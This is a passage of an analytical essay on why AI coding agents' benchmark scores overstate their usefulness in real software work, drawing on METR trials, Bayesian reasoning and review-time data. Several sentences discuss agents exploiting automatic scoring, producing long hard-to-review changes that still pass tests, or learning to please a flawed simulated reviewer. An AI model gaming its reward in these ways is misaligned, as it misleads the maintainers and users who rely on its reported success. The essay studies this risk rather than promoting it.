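$$t_{98} = 12\ \text{hours} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 15\ \text{minutes}$$

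This is only a rough illustration, because METR's curve doesn't fit the high end separately. Kwa thinks measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. A long time horizon is good evidence that agents can do longer self-contained software tasks than before, but much weaker evidence about how long a user can leave them unsupervised.

### From a slowdown to a speedup

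When METR published its late-2025 estimates, Bowley saw posts claiming that new research had found an 18% productivity boost. Anyone who had taken the earlier slowdown as a measure of the realism gap could conclude that the gap had closed. METR doesn't trust the estimate, as described earlier, but that conclusion would be wrong even if the trial had gone perfectly.

Figures from METR's review of agent pull requests show that the same change in total time can come from either the people or the agent. A task took 78 minutes by hand, and an unusable draft took 42 minutes to repair. If no drafts are usable, 51 minutes of prompting and checking makes the task 19% slower than doing it by hand, and 22 minutes makes it 18% faster. That whole change could come from people prompting and checking faster, while the agent's work stayed as bad as before. Total time would fall by the same amount if prompting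 and checking still took 51 minutes but the share of usable drafts rose from zero to 69%, which would be a big improvement in the agent.

The 18% also applies only to the developers who returned from the first trial. For the new recruits, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects, METR estimated a speedup of 4%. If big, old projects held AI back, the new recruits should have gained more. The difference may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap so much, but anyone who cites the 18% as proof that the gap has closed should also explain the 4%.

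The result is at most weak evidence that AI tools had become more helpful, and it does not show whether the models, the tools or the developers' habits had improved.

### Speedups and low success rates

A speedup doesn't show that an agent is competent alone. The best counterexample is the early trial of GitHub Copilot, where programmers using it built a small web server in 56% less time. That version suggested code as people typed, and nobody would have expected it to build the server by itself. In Project Fetch, the team using Opus 4.1 worked about twice as fast as the team without it, but the model had got stuck on the same robot when Anthropic's staff tested it without human help.

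The same distinction matters for much stronger models. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A model can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone, because people may still choose what to work on and catch its mistakes. In its test of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR thought full automation unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that test before METR approved it.

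A trial can also show a large speedup because its tasks resemble the agent's training. In METR's pilot, people used AI to make a script run faster, so the 1.8-fold gain does not rule out a large realism gap on tasks that nobody can score automatically.

People also make the opposite mistake with low success rates. In the newsletter post *An earlier METR study placed AI tools in a more positive light*, top-carbon-chauvinist says a 50% success rate makes AI "essentially useless on its own". But METR chose the 50% level when it defined the time horizon, and agents usually do better on shorter tasks.

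The words "on its own" are fair for someone who can't check the agent's work, but someone who can may still save time, as the maintainer in the billing example did with an agent that never passed the tests.

Even when agents complete few real projects, such as the 15.8% in the Remote Labor Index, a client could still benefit from using them if checking the work is quick or if the client can predict which projects will go well. A low completion rate is good evidence that agents can't replace the people who do the work. To find out whether agents help those people, researchers also need to measure how long drafts take to check and repair.

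### How far should a slowdown move a belief?

Becker and colleagues were more careful than many of their readers. They wrote that the slowdown is "some evidence" that AI is less capable in real use than common benchmarks suggest. This is reasonable, because an agent that does badly on real work will produce worse drafts, which make a slowdown more likely. But it is hard to decide how much weight to give this evidence.

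Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Let G mean that agents have a large realism gap and D mean that a trial finds a slowdown. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(\text{not } G \mid D)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid \text{not } G)}$$

The last fraction is how many times more likely a slowdown is with a large gap than without one. If the two probabilities are close, the slowdown should hardly change anyone's belief about whether there is a large gap.

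Since overhead can cause a slowdown too, the probabilities should depend on it. This table gives some made-up chances that a trial finds a slowdown:

| | Heavy overhead | Light overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Large realism gap | 90% | 40% |
| No large realism gap | 60% | 10% |

A reader might think a large gap is as likely as not, and that there's a 60% chance of heavy overhead whether or not there's a large gap. The chance of a slowdown is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% with a large gap, and 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% without one. A slowdown is 1.75 times as likely with a large gap, so seeing one should raise the reader's belief in a large gap from 50% to about 64%.

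A reader who forgot about overhead would use only the right-hand column, where a slowdown is four times as likely with a gap as without one. That reader's belief in the gap would rise to 80%. On these numbers, the slowdown is stronger evidence for heavy overhead than for a gap, because the first reader's belief in heavy overhead should rise from 60% to about 82%.

METR's slowdown surprised nearly everyone, so it can seem like stronger evidence than it is. A surprising result supports the gap only if it was more likely with a gap than without one. If a reader had given a slowdown a 3% chance with a large gap and a 2% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, and the reader's belief in the gap would rise from 50% to 60%.

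Further evidence can easily matter more than the slowdown. Suppose a separate test finds that the same agent does much worse when researchers add one realistic feature, and that this result is eight times as likely if there's a large gap than if there isn't. The result would raise the first reader's belief in a large gap from 64% to about 93%. These numbers are invented, but a direct test would probably still matter more than the slowdown in practice, because it rules out most other explanations.

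The example treats overhead and the realism gap as unrelated causes. If an agent's training makes its work hard to check, they aren't.

### When overhead is part of the gap

Some of the overhead in working with an agent comes from the agent's work. Review takes longer when an agent writes ten times as much code as necessary or edits unrelated files. Some also comes from the developer, and a training environment isn't responsible for the time a developer spends on social media after the agent has finished. Someone who believes that agents are highly competent might dismiss both kinds of overhead as noise caused by slow or badly organized people.

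In its August 2025 comparison, METR argued that agents trained with automatic rewards may do better on work a program can grade than on work it can't. METR also warned that pushing up automatic scores may encourage agents to exploit the scoring without making people more productive.

The same argument applies to review time. An agent might fix a bug with either of two changes that both pass the tests. The first is 40 lines long with a clear explanation, and a maintainer can check it in 10 minutes. The second is 400 lines long and takes 40 minutes to check. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, training doesn't favor the first change over the second. If the reward also drops by 0.01 for each minute of review, the short change earns 0.9 and the long one earns 0.6, so training favors the short one.

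The extra 30 minutes would count as overhead in a trial, even though they would come from a feature that the training environment lacked. Subtracting all overhead before judging the agent would hide this part of the gap. But not all overhead should be attributed to the agent, because people also take time to review a colleague's work. A fairer measure is how much longer reviewers take on an agent's change than on an equally correct change by a person, when they don't know whether a person or an agent made each change.

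Evidence on whether agents make review harder is mixed. Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms and found that reviews became longer and had more comments after firms adopted agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in 103 code repositories with 228 developers in repositories where agents weren't active. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes this to wider changes in software development.

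Awan found that pull request descriptions grew 77% longer where developers worked with agents, and that testing improved somewhat. Longer descriptions could help reviewers or just give them more to read. The two studies cover different settings, and neither assigned agents at random. Developers in Awan's comparison group may also have used AI privately, which would make the effect of agents look smaller. It's plausible that training makes agents' work harder to review, but nobody has shown how much.

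Training with people could reduce the problem, but people are slow. If each review takes 10 minutes, a million reviews take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. A language model could play the user or the reviewer instead. METR suggests that if models can judge messier work well enough to provide a useful reward, the difference between automatic scoring and human review is less likely to be a lasting barrier. But an agent could learn to please a simulated reviewer that misses what a maintainer would notice.

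### A design that would isolate the gap

METR's pilot with the script kept the task the same and changed the model. To isolate the realism gap, researchers would instead keep the agent, tools and budget the same and change one feature of the task at a time.

| Feature | Version close to training | Version close to real work |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Automatic tests | A maintainer decides whether to merge |
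| Context | Instructions include everything the agent needs | Some knowledge exists only in people's heads |
| Specification | A clear, complete description | The original request, with its gaps |
| Presence of a person | Nobody answers questions | A user answers questions but doesn't edit the work |

Scoring is the easiest feature to isolate because researchers can score the same work twice. METR (2026) came close to this in the SWE-bench study mentioned earlier. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, along with 47 of the original human changes that the projects had once accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

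The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so some of the drop under human review has nothing to do with AI. A fair measure should compare the agent's loss with people's loss:

$$R = \frac{a_1 / a_0}{h_1 / h_0}$$

Here a₀ and a₁ are the agent's success rates before and after the change in the task, and h₀ and h₁ are people's. If R is 1, the change lowers both rates by the same proportion. METR's averages imply that about 58% of the agents' solutions passed the tests and about 23% would also have passed the maintainers' review. For people, the figures were 100% and 68%. The agents therefore kept about 40% of their successes under the stricter standard, while people kept 68%, so R is (23/58)/(68/100), or about 0.58.

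This is better evidence about a gap than any slowdown is, because the work stayed the same and only the scoring changed. Some changes passed the tests but broke other code or failed to solve the problem, so the maintainers' objections weren't all about style.

The figure of 0.58 still has errors in both directions. The human changes had already been through review, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback, which makes the agents look worse. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which makes the agents look better. METR doesn't think the result shows a basic limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompts could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may have a different R.

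Varying the context and specification takes more work. OpenAI points out that people wrote the issues in open-source projects for each other, often during long discussions, so the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. If a test requires something missing from the description, a failure isn't good evidence of a weakness in the agent. To vary the information agents get, researchers would need to write a complete version of each task, remove one piece of information at a time, and check that a correct solution can still pass.

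When a person is present, researchers should score the agent's work before the person fixes anything. Otherwise, the person's skill would hide the agent's errors, as it does in a trial. Researchers should also record how long the person spends answering questions and reviewing, since that time may be part of the gap.

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in success from 60% to 40%, researchers need roughly 95 tasks in each version, which can be manageable, and fewer if they use the same tasks in both. But changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. In the billing example, leaving out the date order ruins every run if the agent works alone, but may delay the agent by only ten seconds if it can ask the maintainer. Testing every combination of the four features would take 16 versions.

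Even then, a low R shows only that a feature hurts agents more than people. AI companies rarely publish their training environments, so outsiders often have to guess whether the feature was missing from them. A researcher could test the cause directly by training two copies of a small model on the same tasks, only one of them with the feature (such as vague instructions or a reviewer), and then giving both real work. If the copy trained with the feature did clearly better, its training would be the most likely reason. If a better prompt brought the other copy up to the same level, the missing feature would matter much less, because users could make up for it without retraining the model.
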